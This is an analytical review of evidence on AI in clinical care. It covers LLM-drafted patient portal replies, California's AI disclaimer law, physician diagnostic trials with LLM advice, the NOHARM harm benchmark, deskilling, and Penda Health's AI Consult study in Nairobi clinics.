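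Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, found similar results across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few drafts, edited almost all of those they used and did not consistently save time, though many felt less burdened. Feeling less burdened may be a benefit, since editing a draft can be easier than writing from scratch, but it is poor evidence that the drafts are safe.

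The Dutch researchers did not count the errors in the replies that patients received. They took the wide variation in editing as a sign of safe use, but some physicians in Biro's study edited faulty drafts without correcting the errors, so editing is a poor substitute for an error count.

Research on draft quality helps explain why clinicians delete so much. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) used 146,000 portal conversations to compare AI drafts with clinicians' replies, measuring how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into the reply. The best models cut this expected editing work by only 25 to 26 percent, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. Because clinicians differ so much from one another, a draft that doesn't match a clinician's reply is not necessarily wrong.

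More worryingly, Seegmiller and colleagues found that the models struggled to ask the questions clinicians would have asked. If a patient writes that a leg hurts after a long flight, the useful reply may be to ask whether one calf is swollen. A draft that suggests stretches instead could be entirely accurate and still leave a blood clot undetected.

Newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. Drafts from Epic, a large supplier of record systems, averaged 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from two systems that the institution managed, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to edit them less. The study did not establish that the better-rated drafts were safer, and a dangerous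 omission might be harder to catch in a polished draft.

Editing can also add errors. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied nine eye doctors answering 144 questions about cataract surgery. When the doctors told the LLM what to change instead of changing the text themselves, they spent less effort but introduced errors. A clinician who edits this way needs to read the new version as carefully as the first.

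### How many errors reach patients

A simple calculation combines the error rate of the drafts with the quality of the review:

errors reaching patients = drafts used × error rate × share missed on review.

Suppose clinicians use 1,000 drafts and 5 percent contain a significant error. The 5 percent is an assumption, since the true rate depends on the product and the messages. At Biro's miss rate of 66.6 percent, clinicians would send about 33 faulty replies (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.666) and catch the other 17 of the 50 errors.

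| Scenario | Error rate | Share missed | Faulty replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 66.6% | 33 |
| Reviewers miss half as many | 5% | 33.3% | 17 |
| Drafts contain half as many errors | 2.5% | 66.6% | 17 |
| Half as many errors, and reviewers relax | 2.5% | 80% | 20 |
| Half as many errors, and reviewers catch none | 2.5% | 100% | 25 |

Halving either factor has the same effect in theory, but to miss half as many errors, clinicians would have to read every draft more closely for as long as the hospital uses the tool. If this took 30 extra seconds per draft, clinicians would spend more than eight extra hours on 1,000 drafts, or about half an hour for each error caught. It would also cancel out the 20 seconds that the New York clinicians saved. A better model or prompt takes some work to build and test, but it then improves every draft without taking more of anyone's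 time.

The last row is the strongest argument for improving the drafts first. Because the reviewers in Biro's study missed two thirds of the errors, cutting the error rate by more than a third would leave fewer faulty replies even if the reviewers stopped catching any errors. With good reviewers who missed only 10 percent, halving the error rate would not make up for such a lapse, and the number of faulty replies would rise from 5 to 25.

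A hospital can also lower the error rate by choosing which messages get a draft. The New York researchers propose drafting replies only where a draft is likely to help, mainly to reduce clutter (NYU Tandon, *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*). The same policy could make replies safer if the hospital kept drafts for routine questions and excluded messages about new symptoms. A person or a model would still have to sort the messages, and an LLM that misjudges urgency when drafting may also misjudge it when sorting.

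Automated checking is another option. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes a second LLM that receives the patient's message, the draft and data from the record, then identifies and classifies any error in the draft. Fatigue doesn't affect such a checker, but it may miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested five kinds of remedy for this problem in clinical notes, and none made the checker usable on single notes. Biro's two most dangerous drafts were wrong mainly because they left out the urgency.

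The 33 faulty replies per 1,000 are not all harm that AI adds, because clinicians also make errors when they write replies themselves.

### When California requires a disclaimer

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about a patient's clinical information. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which lists the law among existing rules, each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human provider or employee.

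The disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of an email and throughout an online chat, according to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024). Messages about appointments or bills don't need one, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024). California's two medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the law.

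The law separates full from supervised autonomy by requiring a disclaimer on replies that software sends by itself, but not on those that a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed. Apparently, the reasoning is that a message becomes the clinician's own once they review and send it, just as a letter typed by an assistant would.

Biro's results cast doubt on this exemption, which depends on whether a physician reviewed the message, not on whether the review caught any errors. If a physician reads the draft about the child with ketoacidosis, notices nothing wrong and sends it, the parents get no disclaimer and have every reason to think that a doctor has considered their child's symptoms. A medical board would also struggle to prove that a physician had not read a message.

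There is still a good case for the exemption. A disclaimer doesn't show the patient which sentence is wrong, so it would do little for the parents in this example unless it prompted them to call. If every AI-assisted reply carried one, patients would probably learn to ignore it, even on messages that no human had seen. It would also be odd to require a disclaimer on a reply that kept only six words of the AI's draft. Finally, the exemption gives clinics a reason to have a clinician review each message, because reviewed messages don't need a disclaimer.

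These arguments justify the exemption as a rule about responsibility, but they don't show that a reviewed message is safe. A hospital could go further than the law and tell patients when AI helped write a reply that a clinician then checked. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reproduces a draft with such a disclosure, which says that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named person. However, that line was in the draft before the physician had edited anything. For such a statement to mean much to the patient, the clinician should have to add it after reading the reply.

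## Diagnostic advice from AI to the physician

A physician who is unsure what is wrong with a patient can describe the case to an LLM and ask for possible diagnoses. This is the advisory form of supervised autonomy. In most trials so far, physicians with an LLM have done better than physicians without one, but no better than the LLM alone. These results suggest that the advice is useful, but they raise doubts about whether the physician's judgement adds anything to the LLM's, which is the premise of this arrangement.

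### Physicians with and without an LLM

The awkward result first drew attention in a trial from late 2023, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024). Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google or the reference work UpToDate, and the other half had only the usual resources. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

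Physicians' median diagnostic score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent.

Inexperience may explain part of this. More than a quarter of the participants had used an LLM once or never, and all participants wrote their own prompts, whereas the researchers had refined the prompt behind the 92 percent score. That score also warrants some caution because it comes from three runs on six cases. The written cases gave GPT-4 the symptoms, examination findings and test results in an organized form. In a clinic, someone must first ask the right questions and notice the relevant signs.

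GPT-4 helped more with decisions about testing and treatment. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial in which 92 physicians answered questions about such decisions in five cases, and those with GPT-4 performed significantly better, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician.

Later trials changed how the advice reached the physician. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused Goh's six cases and marking scheme with 70 physicians and a customised GPT-4. The model was designed to form its own opinion, list where it agreed and differed with the physician's, and criticise both. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 wrote down their answers first and could then revise them. Their first answers, which averaged 75 percent, served as the baseline for physicians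 without AI.

Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 percent overall and those who saw it second averaged 82 percent, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Among physicians who saw the AI's opinion second, the score on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw it. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of that improvement might have come from taking a second look.

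Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors in the AI's advice, so their trial doesn't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. Having physicians write their own answer first is the more cautious choice. Pan, Liu and Liu, in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, would allow an LLM to suggest possible diagnoses only if the physician also reasons independently, and would never delegate the final diagnosis. If the AI-first result holds up, physicians who answer first will make somewhat worse decisions when the AI is right.

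A trial in Pakistan found a much larger benefit. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* randomly assigned 60 physicians, all trained to use AI, to work with or without an LLM on up to six cases. The LLM raised the average score by 27.5 points after adjustment.

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
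| Everett and colleagues (means) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% or 90%, as the paper gives both |
| Trained physicians in Pakistan (means) | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above physicians with AI |

The AI alone scored highest in every row, though in the Everett trial its lead over physicians with AI could be due to chance. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did not beat the AI alone. One possible reason is that people, especially experts, tend to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are.

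Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, credits the Pakistani gain to the training. But both groups had received the training, so the trial measured the effect of LLM access on trained physicians. The gain was 27.5 points, compared with 2 points in Goh's trial. Training may well explain some of that difference, but the Pakistani physicians also started from a far lower score and had more room to improve.

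All of these physicians worked from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested advice that appeared during a conversation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose voices and answers GPT-4o generated. In a random selection of these consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. Consultations with the assistant took about a tenth longer.

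The researchers chose difficult cases and did not let the doctors look anything up, so the benefit would probably be smaller in everyday practice. One of the researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The improvement in the doctors' first choice of diagnosis, from 47.8 to 57 percent, could have been due to chance.

### When the advice is wrong

Average scores don't show what happens when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a trial that tested this between June and August 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians had access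 to unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six.

Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

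These figures average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the flawed advice did not lower scores in the other three, scores in the cases with errors fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the other participants' scores did not fall, the drop among those who consulted it would be closer to 40 points.

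The trial report attributes the whole fall to automation bias. That goes too far, because the comparison group received good AI advice, although Qazi describes it as unassisted in his talk. Physicians given a wrong recommendation also miss the help that correct advice would have given, and this loss is separate from automation bias, in which wrong advice pulls them away from a diagnosis they would otherwise have made.

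The missing help could explain much of the drop in scores. In the group's earlier trial, access to an LLM raised scores by 27.5 points. Losing that benefit in half the cases would lower the average by about 14 points, which matches the drop in the second trial. The match is partly luck, since scores were generally higher in the second trial, but it shows why that trial needed a third group with no AI advice. Without one, it can't establish whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

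Twenty hours of training that included critical evaluation did not enable these physicians to catch the errors reliably. The training may still have reduced the damage, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so the size of any reduction is unknown. A hospital that relies on a course as its main protection against wrong advice has little evidence to support that choice.

A mammography study provides stronger evidence that people abandon sound judgement, although it did not involve generative AI. In the study, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it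 was wrong. Even a beginner would presumably score higher than 19.8 percent unaided, so the wrong suggestions seem to have led them to abandon sound judgements. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

The Spanish simulation included the comparison that Qazi's trial lacked. The assistant also ran silently in consultations where the doctor couldn't see it, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without its influence. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 percent of consultations when it was visible and 38.8 percent when it was hidden. The 17-point gap may reflect automation bias or chance (P = 0.09). Difficult cases mislead both doctors and software, and the 38.8 percent is the more useful figure because it shows that counting every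 shared mistake as overreliance would greatly exaggerate the problem.

Real clinics might also differ from experiments in which researchers plant the errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of copying in the notes of physicians whose patients had used a chatbot before the visit. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish these notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, which the paper calls compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the AI's assessments. This result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the comparison would miss a handful of copied errors. And if the chatbot and the physician usually reach the same conclusion, the notes will look alike whether or not the physician thought independently.

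Changing how AI advice is displayed may help physicians more than telling them to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

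The cues direct a busy physician's attention to the doubtful cases, where it is most useful. But they work only if the other LLMs notice the mistake, and a green light on a wrong diagnosis could be worse than no light. Other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer easily, but they may share the errors ChatGPT makes on its own. Numerical ratings are also unreliable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on evaluating medical AI, cites work by Nasser in which LLM judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to Cohen's kappa) of about 0.04.

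### Measuring harm instead of exam knowledge

Exam scores are weak evidence of safety, so Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark to measure harm. They took 100 written consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked a specialist for advice, altered the details to protect the patients, and added ten variants of each with irrelevant changes. They then listed 4,249 actions a physician might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed).

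Recommending a harmful action counts as an error of commission, and leaving out a needed one as an error of omission. An error is severe only if all three raters gave the action the most extreme score. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to the drug nivolumab and wants to continue it. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the infusion more slowly, with medication to prevent a reaction.

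The current version of the paper focuses on 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical literature or guidelines before answering. Most of the testing took place in May and June 2026. Depending on the system, between 2.9 and 24.6 percent of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80 percent of these errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, with no significant differences among them. All the models did worse on variants of the cases with irrelevant changes, even though the correct advice was the same, but the clinical tools handled these variants better than general LLMs did.

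For comparison, Wu and colleagues also scored a physician who does nothing. Inaction had the potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than any LLM's. This comparison matters where a patient would otherwise wait months for a specialist, though few doctors respond to a puzzling case by doing nothing.

These percentages measure how often patients could be harmed if someone followed the advice to the letter and did nothing else, not how often patients were injured. The marking software was also strict, so it often counted an action as omitted when the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange anyway.

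In April 2026, Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They did better in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but the gains were modest, and even with AI they scored below the leading LLMs alone. The pattern had hardly changed since Goh's trial, more than two years and several generations of models earlier.

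The score combines precision, *P* (the share of the recommendations that experts thought appropriate), with recall, *R* (the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included). Severe items count 24 times as much as mild ones. The two combine as

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A physician who recommends only appropriate actions (*P* = 1) but writes down half of what the experts wanted (*R* = 0.5) scores 0.67. Another who includes 90 percent of the appropriate actions (*R* = 0.9) but makes one inappropriate recommendation in ten (*P* = 0.9) scores 0.90. The formula therefore penalises brevity heavily. Physicians typing a plan may leave out what they regard as obvious, while an LLM writes out everything. This probably explains some of the LLMs' lead over physicians, although the ranking of the models barely changed when the researchers penalised long answers.

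Another possible explanation is that physicians underused GPT-5.4. The chat records show that they sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average and often left out appropriate recommendations it had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 as they had used it. So the physicians knew things that the AI missed.

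That theoretical plan might be unpleasant for a patient, who would have to undergo everything anyone suggested. The raters considered medical harm but not cost or inconvenience, so the benchmark can't show when a plan is too thorough.

A second AI could also review the first one's advice. In the NOHARM tests, this reduced potential harm when the final reviewer was a strong model, and it worked better when the models came from different companies than when a model reviewed itself. Some combinations did worse than a single good model. The software that marked the answers agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This seems to contradict Nasser's finding on LLM judges, but the software matched each answer against a list of expert ratings, and no such list exists for a new patient.

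### How doctors check the advice

Trials show how often checking fails but little about how doctors check. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 German doctors training as general practitioners. Eight used AI daily and seven several times a week, mostly free versions on their own devices. Their most common clinical use was to look for diagnoses they hadn't considered.

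Twelve trainees compared the AI's answers with guidelines or reference works they trusted. Nine relied on their own knowledge to judge whether an answer was plausible, six looked at the sources the AI cited, and six questioned the AI further. Comparing with a guideline is the best of these checks because the guideline doesn't depend on the AI. Asking the AI whether it is sure is probably the weakest, since several trainees said that it sounds certain until someone contradicts it.

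Checking an AI's advice against one's own knowledge works least well when it is most needed, because doctors ask for advice when they are unsure. As one trainee put it, to notice a mistake "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge". Seven of the trainees said general practitioners are especially at risk because they often work alone, with no colleague nearby to ask. Fourteen of the 17 insisted that the decision remained theirs, but three admitted that an AI's answer had strongly influenced them.

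Many of the trainees worked out their own diagnosis first, then used the AI to confirm it. Nine warned that this can create false security. The Everett trial suggests they are right, because the AI's second opinion was often not independent. When the AI had the physician's answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of the sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when it didn't. This happened even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case before considering the physician's view.

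A made-up example shows how much this weakens the reassurance. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis is right 70 percent of the time. An independent AI agrees with 90 percent of the doctor's correct diagnoses and 10 percent of the wrong ones. When the two agree, the chance that the diagnosis is right is

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95.

Now suppose that in half of all cases the AI repeats the doctor's view. It then agrees with 95 percent of the correct diagnoses and 55 percent of the wrong ones, and the chance that a diagnosis they agree on is right drops to about 80 percent. The doctor can't tell this agreement from an independent one, but can easily avoid the problem by giving the LLM the facts of the case in a new chat, without offering an opinion.

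### Loss of skill

If checking depends on what the physician knows, it matters whether using AI erodes that knowledge. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* (Harvey, 2025) reports on a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using AI routinely. Experienced doctors became worse at detecting growths when they worked without it.

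This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The software helps doctors spot growths on a screen and is not generative AI. Losing some alertness at a visual task is different from forgetting how to reason about chest pain.

For LLMs, the evidence is thinner still. According to the review *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, warnings that trainees may accept answers too early come from opinion pieces and surveys. Of the 17 German trainees, 11 feared that AI would make doctors less able to think critically, and eight feared that it would weaken their factual knowledge. One said that their memory was already getting worse because they could look everything up. But ten said that AI helped them learn. These are impressions from people who had used the tools for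 a short part of their careers. A proper test would examine doctors without an LLM before and after months of using one, and compare them with doctors who had not used one.

Trainees may be the greatest concern, because they may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. These missing skills would be hard to detect from physicians' scores when they work with AI, because the AI would still be right in most cases. The problem would appear when the AI is wrong and the patient depends on the doctor to notice.

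## AI that checks clinicians' decisions in Kenyan clinics

An LLM can also look for mistakes in decisions a clinician has already made. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult to do this using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool has only supervised autonomy because the clinician makes every decision, but it gives advice without being asked.

Most of the visits involve clinical officers, who study for three years, complete a one-year internship and often have no senior colleague to consult. Penda had already given them reminders based on fixed rules. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that these reminders, along with other quality work, raised adherence to guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent, but the reminders covered only some common conditions. In 2024, Penda added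 an LLM that clinicians could consult by clicking a button. An audit of 100 cases found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored it when it was right. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs in the background of every visit.

### One visit, step by step

In one case, a mother brings in a two-year-old who has vomited four times. The clinical officer records the complaint, then the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. Each time the officer moves on from a completed field, the software sends GPT-4o the record so far, without the patient's name. It also sends instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise local guidelines and give examples of good and bad entries. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

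Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red, for serious concerns, opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the plan unchanged.

The child's blood test shows low haemoglobin and very small red cells, which are signs of anaemia, but the officer diagnoses only bacterial tonsillitis. AI Consult returns a red alert about the anaemia and suggests looking for a cause such as iron deficiency. The officer adds iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses, and the software checks the record again.

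The alert did not flag the diagnosis of tonsillitis, which stayed in the record even though the child had no fever and had tested negative for strep, the most common bacterial cause. AI Consult always receives the clinician's view before it generates a response. In the Everett trial, the LLM's answer was much more likely to match the clinician's when it received the clinician's view first. The absence of an alert is therefore not an independent second opinion.

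Penda first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

### How the 2025 study worked

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult from 30 January to 18 April 2025. After some departures, 57 clinicians had access and 49 did not. The software ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

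The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits in the AI group, while the paper lists 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits. The error doesn't affect the results.

OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had used AI Consult, scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 counted as an error. When two physicians rated the same record, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Random disagreement like this is more likely to hide a difference between groups than to create one, but it makes the error rates less certain.

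From March onwards, diagnostic errors were 16.0 percent less common with AI Consult (95 percent confidence interval 6.9 to 24.2) and treatment errors were 12.7 percent less common (6.8 to 18.3). The paper reports that AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits, or about 5.5 per hundred visits. If 5.5 is 16 percent of the rate without AI Consult, that rate must have been about 35 per hundred. The same calculation gives the figures in the other rows.

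| Type of error | Errors per 100 visits without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Errors avoided | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28 | 19 | 8.8 | 31.8% |
| Investigations | 35 | 31 | 3.6 | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35 | 29 | 5.5 | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57 | 50 | 7.2 | 12.7% |

Half of the visits with AI Consult still contained a treatment error. Many of these errors were probably minor, since prescribing an unnecessarily broad antibiotic was enough for a score of 2.

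Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors and 29,000 treatment errors a year across Penda's 400,000 visits. Both estimates are probably too high. The researchers excluded about a third of the visits Penda had during the study, mostly because clinicians don't usually write notes for those kinds of visits (over-the-counter medicine purchases, for example). Without them, the estimates fall to about 14,000 and 18,000.

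OpenAI made the model, paid for this study, advised on the tool's development, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. The random assignment and blinded ratings offer some protection against bias, and the researchers published their analysis code, but an independent test was still needed.

### What the rollout added

In February, clinicians with AI Consult had received some training but little encouragement to use it, and they ignored many red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the last check of at least one part of the record was still red. This share started at 35 to 40 percent in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts.

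In March, Penda began a campaign to change this. At each clinic, respected colleagues called peer champions showed others how to use the tool and gave weekly feedback. Managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Clinicians also learned how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because an alert about a medicine helps little once the patient has collected it. The share left in red fell to 20 percent among clinicians with AI Consult but stayed at about 40 percent among the others.

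The effect on errors also seemed to grow. The relative reduction in diagnostic errors was 6.4 percent in the first month and 16.0 percent afterwards, while the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3 to 12.7 percent. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the model achieved about a third of the effect without the campaign.

The evidence that the campaign increased the tool's effect is fairly weak. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the growth could be due to chance for diagnosis (P ≈ 0.18) and is borderline for treatment (P ≈ 0.07). The effect on investigations shrank slightly, from 13.8 to 10.3 percent. Penda also improved the software during the first month, when slow responses and unreliable alerts had made the tool harder to use, so the growth can't be attributed to the campaign alone.

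The contributions of the model and the rollout are hard to separate in any case, because they multiply:

relative fall in errors ≈ share of errors flagged × share of those then corrected.

If AI Consult flagged half of all errors and clinicians corrected a quarter of those, errors would fall by 12.5 percent. Persuading clinicians to correct half of the flagged errors would double that reduction to 25 percent without changing the model. The reduction would also be 25 percent if the model flagged every error and clinicians still corrected a quarter of them. This calculation leaves out any new errors that bad alerts cause.

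The coaching may also have helped independently of the AI. Clinicians without AI Consult received no comparable coaching, and people who know that managers are tracking their work may take more care. Separating the effect of the coaching from that of the AI would require a group that received similar coaching but no alerts.

Clinicians with AI Consult also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits with a red result on the first check of any part of the record fell from 45 to 35 percent, while the other group's share stayed at 45 to 50 percent. This is the opposite of the loss of skill that many doctors fear, though clinicians may partly have learned what to write to avoid an alert. The study did not test how they performed once the tool was gone.

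### Where to set the alert thresholds

If a tool raises too many alerts, clinicians start to dismiss them unread, which is known as alert fatigue. Early versions of AI Consult gave red alerts for gaps in the history that were reasonable to point out but unrealistic to fill in a busy clinic. Other alerts flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing.

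Penda dealt with this mainly by rewriting the instructions to GPT-4o, adding examples of what should trigger each colour. The new instructions kept red for missing vital signs but were more lenient about sparse patient histories. Korom and colleagues argue that the three colours limit alert fatigue because only red alerts interrupt the clinician. Clinicians rated about an eighth of the responses, and 94.5 percent of those ratings were positive. But some still complained of too many prompts, and at the end of the study about a third of visits still triggered a red alert at the first check.

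Making only red alerts compulsory also has a drawback, because a yellow alert can matter a great deal. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose fever and stuffy nose looked like a cold to Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart instead of sending him home, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

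The physicians' ratings also show how well the final colour matched the quality of care.

| Part of the visit | Errors when the last check was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative for diagnosis and treatment but almost uninformative for investigations. The physicians still found errors in a third of the treatments that ended on green. This figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that model performance is "no longer the limiting factor", although the model OpenAI tested is now old. Clinicians who relax when they see green may miss errors that they would otherwise have caught.

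### Better care or better notes

The physicians judged each visit from its record, which AI Consult had helped to improve. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who writes down a patient's answers gets a better score than one who asks the same questions but doesn't record the answers. This effect on scores would be greatest in history-taking, where the largest improvement was found.

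Korom and colleagues acknowledge part of the objection. They also had two of OpenAI's models rate the records, and GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5 percent fall in treatment errors, compared with 12.7 percent in the physicians' ratings. They suggest the gap may be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, because clinicians had been writing notes to satisfy an LLM.

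The objection applies less to treatment. After a red alert in one visit, a clinician removed an antibiotic from a toddler's prescription, which changed what the child took as well as the note. The physicians also found fewer inappropriate medicines in the AI group overall. So some of the improvement was probably real, but the records can't show how much.

### Whether patients did better

Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.23), and the study was too small to determine whether the AI affected recovery. Only about 39 percent of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour after a visit may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere.

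Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven of them in the AI group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. One patient died in each group. In the group without AI, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who couldn't see the red alerts the software generated. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died even though AI Consult had recommended giving oxygen. This happened in the first weeks of the study, when red alerts did not always appear, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

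A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after the study ended. Its sponsor, the non-profit PATH (2025), wanted to know whether the tool could reduce missed diagnoses and unnecessary repeat visits. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

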